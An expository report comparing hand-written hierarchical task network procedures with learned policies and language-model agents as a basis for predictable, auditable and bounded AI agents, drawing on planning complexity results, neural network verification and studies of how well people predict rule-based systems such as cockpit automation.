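# Written procedures versus learned policies as a basis for predictable AI agents

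## Written procedures, learned policies and what predictability means

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly observes its situation, acts and observes the result. Designers have two broad ways to determine what an agent does next. A written procedure is an expert's description of the steps and the conditions under which each applies, in a form that other people can inspect and software can follow. A learned policy is a mapping from situations to actions that a training process produces and stores as numerical parameters. Hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, a branch of automated planning, uses written procedures. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, produces learned policies, as does the training of the language models that now drive agents for programming, customer service and office work.

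A procedure that people can read should make an agent easier to predict, to check afterwards and to confine. How far this is true depends on what "predict" means and on how much of the agent's behaviour the procedure actually controls.

### How a hierarchical planner works

An HTN planner works on tasks. Some are actions, which the agent can execute directly, and the rest are compound tasks, which the planner must break down. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (Rizzo, Muñoz-Avila and Aha, 2026) uses a formal definition from Ghallab and colleagues. An action has a name, parameters, preconditions that must hold before it can run, and effects on the variables that describe the world. A method has a name, the compound task it serves, its own preconditions and a sequence of subtasks. A planning problem is a triple P = (Σ, s₀, T), where Σ holds the actions and methods, s₀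 is the initial state and T is the list of tasks to accomplish. The solution is a plan, a sequence of actions ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩ that the planner reaches by applying methods.

The methods contain the expert's knowledge. *SHOP2* (Nau, Au and colleagues, 2011) presents a planner that won an award at the 2002 International Planning Competition. The paper notes that methods generally describe the "standard operating procedures" of a domain. The table below shows a small example, a shop's procedure for refund requests. Names in capitals are compound tasks, and names in lower case are actions.

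| Task | Method | Applies when | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANDLE_REFUND | standard | always | VERIFY, DECIDE, CLOSE |
| VERIFY | by order number | the message contains an order number | find_order, match_name |
| VERIFY | by account | there is no order number, but the customer is logged in | find_account, pick_order |
| DECIDE | refund | delivery was at most 30 days ago and the price is at most $200 | pay_refund |
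| DECIDE | exchange | delivery was at most 30 days ago and the customer accepts a replacement | ship_replacement |
| DECIDE | escalate | always | assign_to_supervisor |
| CLOSE | standard | always | write_to_customer, close_ticket |

The planning loop in SHOP2, slightly simplified, runs as follows:

1. Take a task that no other remaining task has to precede. If no tasks remain, return the plan.
2. If the task is an action, check its preconditions in the current state. If they hold, add the action to the plan and update the state with its effects. If they do not, this line of search fails.
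3. If the task is compound, find the methods whose preconditions hold, choose one and replace the task by that method's subtasks. If no method applies, this line of search fails.
4. After a failure, go back to an earlier choice and try another option. Otherwise return to step 1.

Suppose a customer writes about order 4417, a $60 kettle that arrived twelve days ago with a cracked lid. She would accept a replacement, and the shop has kettles in stock. The card she paid with has expired, and a valid card is a precondition of pay_refund. The planner replaces HANDLE_REFUND with VERIFY, DECIDE and CLOSE. Only the order-number method fits VERIFY, so the planner adds find_order and match_name to the plan. All three methods for DECIDE apply. If the planner tries them in the order of the table, it starts with the refund. The expired card rules out pay_refund, so the planner goes back to DECIDE and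 chooses the exchange, whose action meets its preconditions. CLOSE has one method. The finished plan is find_order, match_name, ship_replacement, write_to_customer, close_ticket.

The agent has not touched the ticket yet, because the planner has worked only on a description of the shop. *HTN Acting* (De Silva, 2018) contrasts this looking ahead with agents that pick a method and start acting at once. Looking ahead can guarantee that the plan reaches its goal, as long as no action fails and nothing outside interferes. If another customer buys the last kettle in the meantime, the agent needs a new plan. The library is also incomplete, because neither method for VERIFY covers a customer who writes as a guest and leaves out the order number. The planner returns failure for such a customer. In such a case, the agent that Rizzo and colleagues built stays idle until the situation changes.

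### The same job done by a learned policy

A learned policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of taking action a in situation s. In an invented example for the kettle request, a trained policy might give find_order a probability of 0.96 as the first action, find_account 0.02, and all other actions a combined 0.02. The program either draws an action at random according to these probabilities or always takes the most probable one. It then observes the new situation and computes new probabilities.

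If the shop trains the policy by reinforcement learning, it might award a point for each request the agent resolves and deduct five for each refund that breaks the rules. Training then raises the probability of actions that tended to precede high totals. The resulting parameters contain no explicit 30-day rule. Whether the agent treats day 31 differently from day 30 depends on the cases in its training, and if few of those fell near the limit, the agent may apply it inconsistently or on the wrong day.

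Small uncertainties also multiply over a run. If the shop's systems respond the same way every time, the probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

P(a₁, …, a₅) = π(a₁ | s₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × … × π(a₅ | s₅)

If an agent has a 0.96 probability of taking the most likely action at each of five steps, the probability that it does so at all five is about 0.82, so nearly one run in five departs from the most likely sequence.

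A language-model agent does the job in a tool-calling loop. A program sends the model a text that contains instructions, the customer's message and a list of tools with their descriptions. The model returns text that names a tool and fills in its arguments. The program runs the tool, appends the result to the text and sends it all back. The loop ends when the model returns an answer instead of a tool call. The model is still a policy π(a | s), where the situation s is the entire text so far. Its parameters come from general training rather than from this shop's requests, so the shop usually puts its refund rules in the instructions. *One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) points out that the model must then parse the procedure on every run, work out the next step, select the tool and its parameters, interpret the result and decide how to proceed.

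### Four properties under one name

People who call an agent "predictable" may mean any of four properties. An agent is predictable in the strict sense if an observer can correctly state what it will do before it acts. It is consistent to the degree that repeated runs on the same task give the same steps or outcomes. It is auditable if someone can reconstruct the steps it took and check them against the steps the procedure prescribes. It is bounded if all its possible actions, or sequences of actions, are in a set that someone can list in advance.

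The refund planner has all four properties if it tries methods in a fixed order and keeps a log. If it tries them in a random order instead, a customer with a valid card and a cracked kettle may get a refund today but a new kettle tomorrow. Nobody can predict which outcome she will get, and repeated runs differ. The library still allows only six plans, and an auditor can still use the log to match each run to one of them.

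If only the log is missing, a clerk who has the rules and the request can still predict what the agent will do. But a month later, when the stock count has changed and the customer has a new card, nobody can show what the agent did or why. An agent can also be predictable without being consistent. If the shop adds a rule that sends every tenth request to a supervisor as a spot check, the agent may treat two identical requests differently, but anyone who knows the running count can predict both results correctly.

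A learned policy can be consistent even when people can't predict its actions by inspecting it. A neural policy that always takes its most probable action will treat the same request the same way every time, apart from small numerical noise in the hardware, but a person who inspects its parameters still cannot say what it will do on day 31. Running a copy of the agent on a request would show only how it handles that request.

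Some bounds on an agent's actions are stronger than others. Suppose a shop's language-model agent has just two tools, pay_refund with a $200 limit and assign_to_supervisor. The shop knows every kind of action the agent can take, but not how many times it will take each one, so the agent could issue five refunds on one order unless other software limits the number. Now suppose an agent with unrestricted access to the payments database has followed the rules in its last ten thousand requests. An observer who predicts that it will follow them on the next request will nearly always be right, but nothing prevents the agent from taking an action it has never taken before.

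Published work uses these words in different senses, which makes results easy to misread. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses "predictability" only for the match between an agent's stated confidence and its success rate. By that measure, a refund agent that reports 80 percent confidence and succeeds 80 percent of the time is well calibrated, even if nobody can tell whether it will issue a refund or an exchange. The paper calls repeatable behaviour "consistency" and uses "safety" to mean that the harm from failures stays limited. Schabert and Peters use the share of runs that follow the most common sequence of tools as a measure of predictability, which this report calls consistency.

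An agent can be predictable, consistent, auditable and bounded and still be wrong. Dhage (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, notes that a run can be deterministic but wrong, or correct but impossible to reproduce. If the refund library's author types 300 days instead of the 30 the shop intended, the agent keeps all four properties while it refunds kettles that arrived eight months ago. Nau and colleagues report a real example from a planning competition in 2000, where the team behind SHOP, the predecessor of SHOP2, made mistakes in two domain descriptions it wrote by hand. The planner returned incorrect solutions for some problems in those domains, and the judges disqualified it from both domains.

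### Explicit models or growing computation

The case for written procedures comes mostly from planning researchers. Barták (2026), in *On Trustworthy, Explainable, and Verifiable High-Level Autonomy via Hierarchical Planning*, argues that a neural system's internal model may not match its task. For example, a classifier trained to find fish may have learned to detect the colour blue. Neural systems can also be wrong with high confidence on inputs unlike their training data. A hierarchical plan comes with a decomposition tree that shows which method produced each action, and anyone who has the model can check the tree. Barták sees this as useful for hospitals, insurers and factories, which have workflow models and may need to check whether an operation or claim complied with them.

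He concedes that the expert systems of earlier decades gave nonsensical answers when used slightly outside their intended domain, and that someone has to write and maintain the methods. The decomposition structure also stops an agent from responding to situations that the author did not foresee, such as a guest without an order number.

Pat Langley also prefers explicit structure, but not writing it by hand. His 2025 AAAI paper, *Learning Hierarchical Task Knowledge for Planning*, calls hierarchical plan knowledge understandable because it resembles the procedures and subroutines of ordinary programs. Such knowledge also reduces search. A problem with b options at each of d steps has bᵈ possible paths, and dividing it into subproblems lowers the exponent. Choosing one of ten tools at each of five steps gives 100,000 possible sequences. The refund library allows only six, a restriction that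 both speeds up planning and limits what the agent can do.

Langley finds writing methods by hand tedious, expensive and error-prone, and he wants programs to learn them from sample solutions. He admits that two decades of research have not yet replaced writing them by hand. His proposal separates the source of knowledge from its form, which the contrast between written and learned tends to conflate. A learned method can still have preconditions that a person can read.

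The best-known statement of the opposite expectation is *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by the reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton (2019). Sutton starts from the falling cost of computation. He argues that researchers who treat the available computation as fixed can improve a system only by adding human knowledge. Over a slightly longer period than a typical project, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake those that cannot. He cites chess, where massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Search and self-play succeeded in Go some twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat hand-built knowledge of words and phonemes, and in computer vision, deep networks displaced hand-designed features. Sutton concludes that building in knowledge helps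 at first and satisfies the researcher, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from scaling search and learning.

Sutton's argument is about performance, and his essay does not discuss whether anyone can predict or audit the systems that perform best. Barták does not claim that hierarchical planners will outperform learned ones in general. Both could be right, and a shop would then have to choose between an agent that handles more requests and one that it can check. The dispute starts to matter in practice when the performance gap grows so wide that few organisations will accept the weaker agent.

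Evidence from planning research does not settle Sutton's objection to hand-written methods. Nau and colleagues cite experiments in which planners with such methods quickly solved problems orders of magnitude more complicated than those that fully automated planners typically solve, but Sutton's pattern allows for early gains like these. Langley reports steady progress by planners that use little domain knowledge, which has led many researchers to think the extra knowledge unnecessary. Barták points to the Flatland challenge, a railway planning competition in which classical search beat reinforcement learning. But Sutton expects both search and learning to scale, so the result does little to support hand-written methods, and because it dates from 2020, it is weak evidence about current models. An HTN planner is itself a search program, so Sutton's objection applies to its method library rather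 than to its search.

### Hybrids

Many systems combine the two. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* describes work from 1990 in which designers fixed a robot's behaviours and let it learn when to use each, and work from 1991 that did the reverse. Ron Parr's hierarchies of abstract machines, which *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* reviews, let the programmer write a partial policy with "choice" states where the right action is unknown and left to learning. A shop could fix VERIFY and CLOSE this way and train only the choice within DECIDE. If the methods keep their preconditions, the agent would still be limited to six plans, and a clerk could predict every step except the choice within DECIDE, which matters most to the customer.

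Other designs keep the planner in control but use a learned model when the library has no suitable method. Rizzo and colleagues describe one such design, ChatHTN, which queries ChatGPT for a decomposition. ChatHTN might find a way to serve the guest without an order number. But nobody can list all the plans in advance any more, even if the planner still restricts the model to known actions.

Where a language-model agent falls between written procedure and learned policy depends largely on what controls the order of its steps. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents* distinguishes workflows, in which predefined code paths direct the models and tools, from agents, in which the model directs its own process. It recommends workflows for well-defined tasks where predictability and consistency matter. Schabert and Peters draw a similar line between advisory and enforced procedures. In the enforced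 version, a server releases one instruction at a time and withholds the next until the model reports a result. Dhage's controller is stricter and permits exactly one tool in each state. Refund rules that appear only in the instructions are advisory, however precisely they are worded, so an agent that works from them belongs near the learned end of the range.

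## What can be proved from a written procedure

When software enforces a procedure, some statements about the agent hold for every plan it can make, and a person can establish them from the text without running the agent once. The tool for this is the formal grammar, a set of rules for building sentences. Höller, Behnke and colleagues (2014), in *Language Classification of Hierarchical Planning Problems*, treat a method library as such a grammar. Actions correspond to words. Compound tasks correspond to categories such as "noun phrase", which rules replace with smaller parts until only words remain. Methods are the rules, and a finished plan is a sentence. In this notation, the refund library has seven rules, with a vertical bar between alternatives:

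```
HANDLE_REFUND → VERIFY DECIDE CLOSE
VERIFY        → find_order match_name | find_account pick_order
DECIDE        → pay_refund | ship_replacement | assign_to_supervisor
CLOSE         → write_to_customer close_ticket
```

VERIFY has two expansions, DECIDE has three and CLOSE has one, so the grammar generates 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 sentences, each five actions long.

This count ignores preconditions. Höller and colleagues show that the plans for a problem are the sequences that the methods can generate and the agent can execute in the world as the planner describes it. The methods can generate six sequences. For the customer with the cracked kettle and the expired card, the agent can execute two of them, one that ships a replacement and one that goes to a supervisor.

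The first filter gives "bounded" an exact meaning. A correctly programmed planner never returns a sequence that the grammar can't generate, whatever the preconditions are and however the planner chooses among methods. This would hold even if a neural network made the choices. The bound also makes it possible to prove in what order actions occur and how many times. For example, HANDLE_REFUND contains DECIDE once, each expansion of DECIDE is a single action, and no other rule mentions pay_refund, so no plan pays a customer twice. A list of permitted tools alone would not rule out a second payment. Some planners are also allowed to insert actions that no method lists, which loosens the bound. Geier and Bercher (2011) study this variant in *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion*.

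### Short texts with many plans

Now let VERIFY call itself. The shop adds a method for customers who have several orders and may have quoted the wrong one:

```
VERIFY → find_order VERIFY
```

The agent has the same nine actions, but it may now look up one or more orders, with no upper limit, before it decides. The grammar generates another six sentences for each number of extra look-ups, so there are infinitely many plans and no longest one. "Never pay twice" still holds because the new rule only adds look-ups before DECIDE.

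A program can confirm from a procedure's rules that no plan pays a refund twice, even when the list of possible plans is infinite. Höller and colleagues prove that when every method fixes the order of its subtasks, the possible sets of plans are exactly the context-free languages, which also describe nested brackets and much of the syntax of programming languages. Textbook algorithms can check such a language against a simple rule. A programmer writes "never pay twice" as a counter with three states (no refund, one refund, more than one), and the algorithm determines whether any plan can reach "more than one".

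A library without recursion can also allow too many plans for a reader to check one by one. A procedure with twenty tasks in a row and two methods for each needs only forty-one methods, including the one that lists the tasks, and would fit on a few pages. If the choices are independent, it allows 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 plans. A tester who tried a thousand a day would need nearly three years to try them all.

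Plans can grow in length just as quickly. *Tight Bounds for HTN Planning* (Alford, Bercher and Aha, 2015) describes a chain of tasks in which each task after the first expands into two copies of the previous one. The first task produces two actions, the second four, and the twentieth 1,048,576. No task refers back to itself and there is only one plan, but at one action per second, carrying it out would take about twelve days.

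The doubling library is easy to predict once someone does the multiplication. The library with twenty choices is harder to judge because those choices can combine in a million ways. A clerk who knows the facts of one case can trace it by checking twenty conditions, which is far more than anyone can do with a neural policy. But the clerk can't search all the combinations for one that nobody intended, such as one where a price adjustment at step 17 counts a goodwill credit from step 3 a second time. Readable text therefore helps most with predicting single cases. To be sure about all cases, somebody has to think of the property that matters, write it down and have software check it.

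### Whether a plan exists, and whether a log is legal

No algorithm can determine for every HTN problem whether a plan exists, as Erol, Hendler and Nau (1994) proved in *Complexity Results for HTN Planning*. Their proof starts from two arbitrary grammars and turns each into a set of methods. The planner must work on both sets at once, and preconditions make them take turns, so that after the first set adds a letter, the second must add the same letter before the first can continue. A plan therefore exists exactly when the two grammars have a sentence in common, and mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can decide that for every pair of grammars.

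The result is surprising because the planner's world has only finitely many states, which is enough to make the question decidable in planning without methods. There, if a plan passes through the same state twice, the planner can cut out the loop, so it has to examine only finitely many candidates. In HTN planning, the planner can't always do this, because a compound task may require the loop.

A search that keeps trying further decompositions will eventually find a plan if one exists, but may never stop if none does. A working agent therefore needs a time limit, and whether it acts or gives up can then depend on that limit and the speed of the computer, neither of which an observer can read from the library.

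Restricting the library can make the question decidable. The table gives the results of Alford and colleagues for libraries without variables. It also shows how hard it is for an auditor to determine whether a library could have produced a given sequence of actions, using results from *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification* (Behnke, Höller and Biundo, 2015). "Fixed" means that neither the initial tasks nor the subtasks of any method may interleave.

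| Can a task contain itself? | Order of tasks | Does a plan exist? | Could the library have produced this sequence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Fixed | PSPACE-complete | Polynomial time |
| No | May interleave | NEXPTIME-complete | NP-complete |
| Yes | Fixed | EXPTIME-complete | Polynomial time |
| Yes | May interleave | Undecidable | NP-complete |

PSPACE, EXPTIME and NEXPTIME are classes of decidable problems. Every known algorithm for the complete problems in these classes takes exponential time or longer in the worst case. NP-complete problems are probably easier, but no known algorithm for them is fast in the worst case either. Polynomial-time algorithms are usually fast enough for logs of ordinary length.

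These are worst cases over all possible libraries. The refund library, before VERIFY called itself, is in the first row, and a program can go through its six plans quickly. The table matters more to someone who plans to extend a library, because small changes can move the library to another row. Tang and Bercher (2026), in *Symmetries and Other Variations of "End-Recursive" HTN Problems*, start from problems in which every list of tasks contains at most one compound task, in last place. Plan existence stays decidable if either the initial list may contain several compound tasks or some methods put their compound subtask first and others put it last. With both changes, it becomes undecidable. Someone could make the two edits a year apart, find each harmless on its own, and end up with a library for which no general test can determine whether the planner will ever finish.

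Interleaving also makes the auditor's job harder. If an agent works on hundreds of tickets at once and its log lists only action names, the auditor has to work out which find_order belonged to which ticket. *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2024) shows that checking a plan is NP-hard even when the tasks are independent chains, which are fixed lists of steps that may interleave with one another. Behnke and colleagues found that knowing the sequence is executable doesn't help.

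Most of this problem goes away if each log entry records the ticket and the particular use of a method that produced the action. The auditor can then separate the entries and replay each ticket against the rules. Without those two fields, an agent can take a lot of work to audit even if it follows a readable procedure.

### Deterministic but not inspectable

A neural network with fixed parameters is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. It can be as deterministic as any planner, but an engineer can print every parameter and still not see how the agent will treat a whole class of situations.

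For example, a toy network takes the number of days d since delivery and computes a score r. The agent pays a refund if r is positive.

h₁ = max(0, d − 28)

h₂ = max(0, d − 32)

r = 1 − 0.4h₁ + 0.3h₂

The network applies the shop's 30-day rule correctly, since r is 0.2 on day 30 and −0.2 on day 31, but the number 30 appears nowhere in the network. A patient reader can work out the rule from a network with two units, h₁ and h₂, but not from one with many thousands.

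Software can sometimes prove that a network obeys a rule even though nobody can read the rule in its parameters. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, state the problem as follows, for a network f, a set of inputs X and a required property ψ:

∀x ∈ X: ψ(f(x))

For the toy network, X could be all values of d from 31 to 365, and ψ could be the condition that r is negative. A verifier has to rule out a counterexample anywhere in that range, while a test at d = 45 would check only that value.

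The method that takes the least computation is to calculate with intervals. If d lies between 31 and 365, then h₁ lies between 3 and 337 and h₂ between 0 and 333. Putting the extremes into the formula for r gives a range from −133.8 to 99.7. This range includes positive values, so the verifier can't prove anything yet. The range is far too wide because the calculation combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂, although both depend on the same d.

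The verifier can then split the problem at day 32, where the second unit switches on. Between day 31 and day 32, h₂ is zero and r lies between −0.6 and −0.2. From day 32 onwards, both units are active and the formula simplifies to r = 2.6 − 0.1d, which is at most −0.6. Since r is negative in both ranges, the network refuses every refund from day 31 to day 365.

Practical verifiers work much the same way, but with tighter bounds than plain intervals. Incomplete methods stop after the bounding step and may return "unknown". Complete methods keep splitting until they have an answer or run out of time. Each unit can be on or off, so twenty units can produce up to 1,048,576 pieces, the same as the number of plans in the twenty-choice procedure. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, the 2017 paper on the verifier Reluplex by Guy Katz and colleagues established that the verification problem is NP-complete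 for networks of such units.

### How far verification reaches

Katz and colleagues applied Reluplex to the ACAS Xu networks, which issue steering advisories to keep aircraft from colliding. The networks suit verification because they have few inputs, each with a physical meaning. An engineer can write down a property such as "if the other aircraft is close and straight ahead, do not advise staying on course". Checking such properties was a research result in 2017. The MathWorks tutorial *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, available since release R2026a, now shows how to do it with commercial software.

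The tutorial's title refers to an annual competition for verification tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part, on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that eleven teams submitted tools. The rules allow up to six hours per benchmark, or 3.6 minutes per question if there are a hundred questions, and the largest graphics card on offer had 24 GB of memory. Tools earn 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one. Ladner and colleagues still describe the verification of neural networks as "an open problem".

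Typically, the tool has to prove that a classifier keeps its label for one photograph when each pixel changes by at most some small amount. Such a proof covers infinitely many inputs, but all of them are close to that photograph, and it does not cover another photograph of the same object.

Estimates of the largest network these tools can handle depend heavily on what counts as handling it. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, puts the limit at roughly ten million parameters, which is a hundred-thousandth the size of a trillion-parameter model. Above that limit, verifiers run out of time or produce bounds too loose to be useful, and the survey describes all current language models as effectively unverifiable.

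Vorobyov and Ilyushin show why the figure is only a rough guide. They computed bounds for a network with about a billion weights, nearly all in one very wide layer. But that experiment measured memory use, and they don't report that the bounds were tight enough to prove a useful property. Their complete proof was for a network that sorts small images into a hundred classes. Depth is a bigger problem than width. When they split a network between two graphics cards in a way that forced cruder interval calculations, the bounds hardly changed for a two-layer network but differed from the single-card result by up to 792 units for a six-layer network. The bounds were still valid, but a verifier will often return "unknown" when bounds are that loose.

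Language-model agents are hard to verify for reasons besides their size. The rule "no refund after day 30" is a condition on one number for the toy network, but for an agent that reads messages it is a condition on every text in which a customer reveals, in any wording, that the parcel arrived more than 30 days ago. Nobody has a formula for that set of texts, so even a fast enough verifier couldn't check the rule. A proof about one output would also cover only one turn of the loop, and each tool result changes the next input. The shop can still prove things about the ordinary software around the model, such as the $200 limit inside pay_refund.

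### The model and the world

Proofs about a planner differ in how much they depend on its description of the world. The six-plan bound hardly depends on that description because it follows from the methods alone. Even if every precondition in the library is wrong, the planner can't return a seventh plan.

A proof that a plan will succeed is much more fragile, because it assumes that actions have the effects the author wrote down. Suppose the payment service sends the money and then times out. The agent registers a failed action and makes a new plan, which again contains pay_refund. The customer receives two refunds, even though each plan contains no more than one, as was proved. The author can add a precondition that no earlier refund exists for the order, but this works only if the shop's records already show the first payment. The software that carries out the plans may also have faults,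 as when Remote Agent, an AI controller on a NASA spacecraft, deadlocked in flight in 1999.

A proof about a neural network may not hold exactly for the program that runs, because many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers, while computers round them. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it violated the specification within a small tolerance. In principle, judges could then have to accept both one tool's proof of a property and another tool's counterexample to it. The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly, and they put cases that depend on an output error of up to 0.0001 in a separate category. Different software can still give different results for cases extremely close to the boundary. A proof applies to the network as its designers specified it, but *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*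 warns that a malicious compiler can alter the program that runs.

Relying on a proof also means assuming that the inputs are accurate. A proof about a collision-avoidance network concerns the positions that the network receives. If a faulty sensor places the other aircraft a mile from where it is, the network can satisfy every proved property and still steer towards that aircraft.

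## Experiments on whether people can predict a system they can read

Software can prove properties of a whole procedure, but a supervisor deciding whether to step in usually has only her own expectation of what the agent will do next. To test whether reading the rules improves that expectation, researchers show participants a system, give them a new case and ask them to predict the system's output. Researchers usually call a model that people can predict in this way "simulatable".

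### A price formula in plain view

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online task marketplace. Participants estimated apartment prices with help from a linear formula. One version used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while the other added six features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. Some participants saw the formula with all its coefficients, and others saw only the price it produced. Both versions gave the same rounded price for ordinary apartments, so any difference in the answers for those apartments came from what people saw of the formula.

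In the first experiment, about a thousand people worked with one of these four presentations and another 252 had no model. After practicing on ten apartments, the participants with a model moved on to twelve new apartments. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the sale price themselves.

People who could see the two-feature formula guessed its output best. They needed little more than two numbers, $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. People who could see the eight-feature formula did worst, even worse than people who saw no formula. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but they got the same result when they repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices cut to a tenth.

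The result counts against the idea that people always predict a system better when they see more of it. It does not make eight a general limit on what people can follow, because a weighted sum of eight numbers takes mental arithmetic, whereas most preconditions in a method library need only a yes or a no.

The researchers also tested whether seeing the formula helped people catch its mistakes. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. One, which the researchers made up, had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula added $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms, and its price was too high. Participants who could see the formula stayed closer to that price than those who couldn't, so they corrected less of the mistake.

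Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the coefficients distracted people from the odd floor plan. People who had just correctly predicted the formula's high price may also have had that figure in mind when they made their own estimate. Those who saw no formula apparently assumed, wrongly, that the model would allow for the strange layout, and this error moved their own estimates in the right direction.

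Later experiments support this explanation. When participants wrote down their own prices before they encountered the model, the disadvantage of seeing the formula disappeared. It returned in a fourth experiment with 800 people, but mostly disappeared for those who were warned that the apartment was unusual. An organisation that gives its staff readable rules can therefore avoid some of the harm by flagging unusual cases or by asking staff for an independent judgement first.

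The readable formula did help the researchers find its weakness. They saw from the coefficients that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they designed the trick apartments accordingly. They had time and were looking for flaws, while the participants were pricing one apartment after another.

### Explanations of a neural network

A neural network has no short formula to show people, so explanation methods offer a simplified account of a single decision instead. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether five such methods help people predict what a network will do. Their participants were 32 trained undergraduates, some of whom took part twice, and the analysis covers 2,166 predictions. One network classified film review excerpts as positive or negative, and another used personal data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

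In the "forward" test, students studied sixteen examples with the network's outputs and then predicted its output for new inputs. They then studied the same examples again, this time with explanations, and repeated the predictions. In the "counterfactual" test, they saw an input and its output and predicted the network's output for an altered version. The researchers balanced the cases so that random guessing would score 50 percent and knowing the true answer would not help. Without explanations, students scored about 63 percent on film reviews and 71 percent on the income data.

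Explanations rarely raised these scores by much. LIME, a method that fits a simple weighted formula to the network's behaviour near one input, added about 11 percentage points on the income data but only one point on film reviews. A method that shows the most similar known case added nearly 10 points in the counterfactual test and nothing in the forward test. Neither the other methods nor a combination of several brought a clear improvement. Even the two successes call for some caution, because the analysis makes twenty comparisons, and about one would be expected to pass the usual test of significance by chance if no method worked. The margins of error are also too wide to rule out modest benefits.

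One of the film reviews shows how an explanation can fail. The network classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and one method explained the decision with a single word, "bittersweet". The altered sentence began "A teary film", so the explanation no longer applied, and the network switched to negative. Only 7 of 13 predictions were correct. A precondition in a method library is different because the planner itself uses it to decide, so someone who reads a 30-day limit in the refund rule sees the actual rule rather than an approximation that holds near one case.

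The students also rated how well each explanation showed the network's reasons. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students predicted better when they rated an explanation highly. A shop that wants to know whether its clerks can predict the refund agent should therefore give them test cases, because it may learn very little from asking them whether the rules seem clear.

### Pilots and software with fixed rules

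Most people in these experiments had less than a day's experience with the system. Airline pilots, by contrast, train on the systems they supervise and then use them for years. An airliner's flight management system can follow a programmed route from takeoff to landing, using fixed rules that engineers wrote. Pilots learn those rules from manuals and training rather than from the program.

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, tested twenty pilots on a Boeing 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen had flown with such a system for about a thousand hours on average, and six had almost finished training on it. Sarter and Woods introduced failures during an hour's simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco and asked the pilots what the system would do.

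Fewer than six pilots had trouble with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. The results for unusual situations and for predicting the system's next state were much worse:

| What the pilot had to do | Correct, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Say unprompted that aborting a takeoff at 40 knots requires disconnecting the automatic throttle | 4 |
| Predict every mode indication during the takeoff roll | 1 |
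| Give the height at which the go-around mode becomes available | 5 |
| Name all three ways to leave the approach mode once the aircraft has locked on to the landing beams | 3 |
| Explain how the system holds its speed in one common type of descent | 9 |

Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle drives the engines towards takeoff power. If a pilot pulls the levers back without disconnecting it, they move forward again. Sixteen pilots left out the disconnection. One of the four who included it thought it was standard procedure and didn't know what would happen without it.

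Experience made a major difference on only three tasks, although the groups of fourteen and six pilots were too small to tell us much about its effect. Some pilots were surprised by gaps in their own knowledge, and one commented after the flight, "I never knew that I did not know this."

The study shows that trained people can operate rule-based software successfully for a thousand hours and still predict it badly in rare situations. These scores do not measure how often pilots misjudge the system on an ordinary flight, because the researchers chose tasks that earlier surveys and observations had shown to cause trouble. The cockpit also dates from the 1980s.

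### How simple rules produce surprises

Much of the difficulty comes from modes, which are states of the software that change what a given action does. In one cockpit that Sarter and Woods describe, pilots use the same display to enter a descent rate of 2,500 feet per minute or a descent angle of 2.5 degrees, and the two entries look almost alike. The active mode determines whether the software treats the number as a rate or an angle.

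A mode can also change without anyone selecting it. Sarter and Woods list three ways to enter a mode called OPEN DESCENT on an airliner:

- The pilot selects a lower altitude and pulls the altitude knob.
- The pilot pulls the speed knob while the aircraft is in a mode called EXPEDITE.
- The pilot selects a lower altitude while the aircraft is levelling off, within 200 feet of its previous target.

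In OPEN DESCENT, the engines go to idle, and the software ignores altitude limits that the crew programmed earlier. It lowers the nose enough to hold the selected speed. Each rule can be stated in one sentence, but a pilot who selects a lower altitude can't predict the result from the rules alone, because it depends on whether the aircraft is within 200 feet of the old target.

This indirect route into the mode contributed to the crash of an Airbus A320 near Bangalore in 1990. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot didn't know how close the aircraft was to its earlier target and therefore had no reason to expect a mode change. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

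Rules that protect the aircraft can have a similar effect. If a pilot commands too steep a climb, the software switches from the mode that holds the climb rate to one that holds a safe speed. Eleven of the twenty pilots in the simulator could not predict this switch.

Old inputs can affect what the software does long after a crew has stopped thinking about them. In an incident from the researchers' survey of airline pilots, a controller told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. The crew did so but left the old cruising altitude in the computer. When the aircraft reached the descent point shown on its display, it stayed level. Its speed had fallen from 280 to 190 knots by the time the crew worked out why. The crew then started the descent, and the software took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its calculated path, which set off an alert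 at air traffic control.

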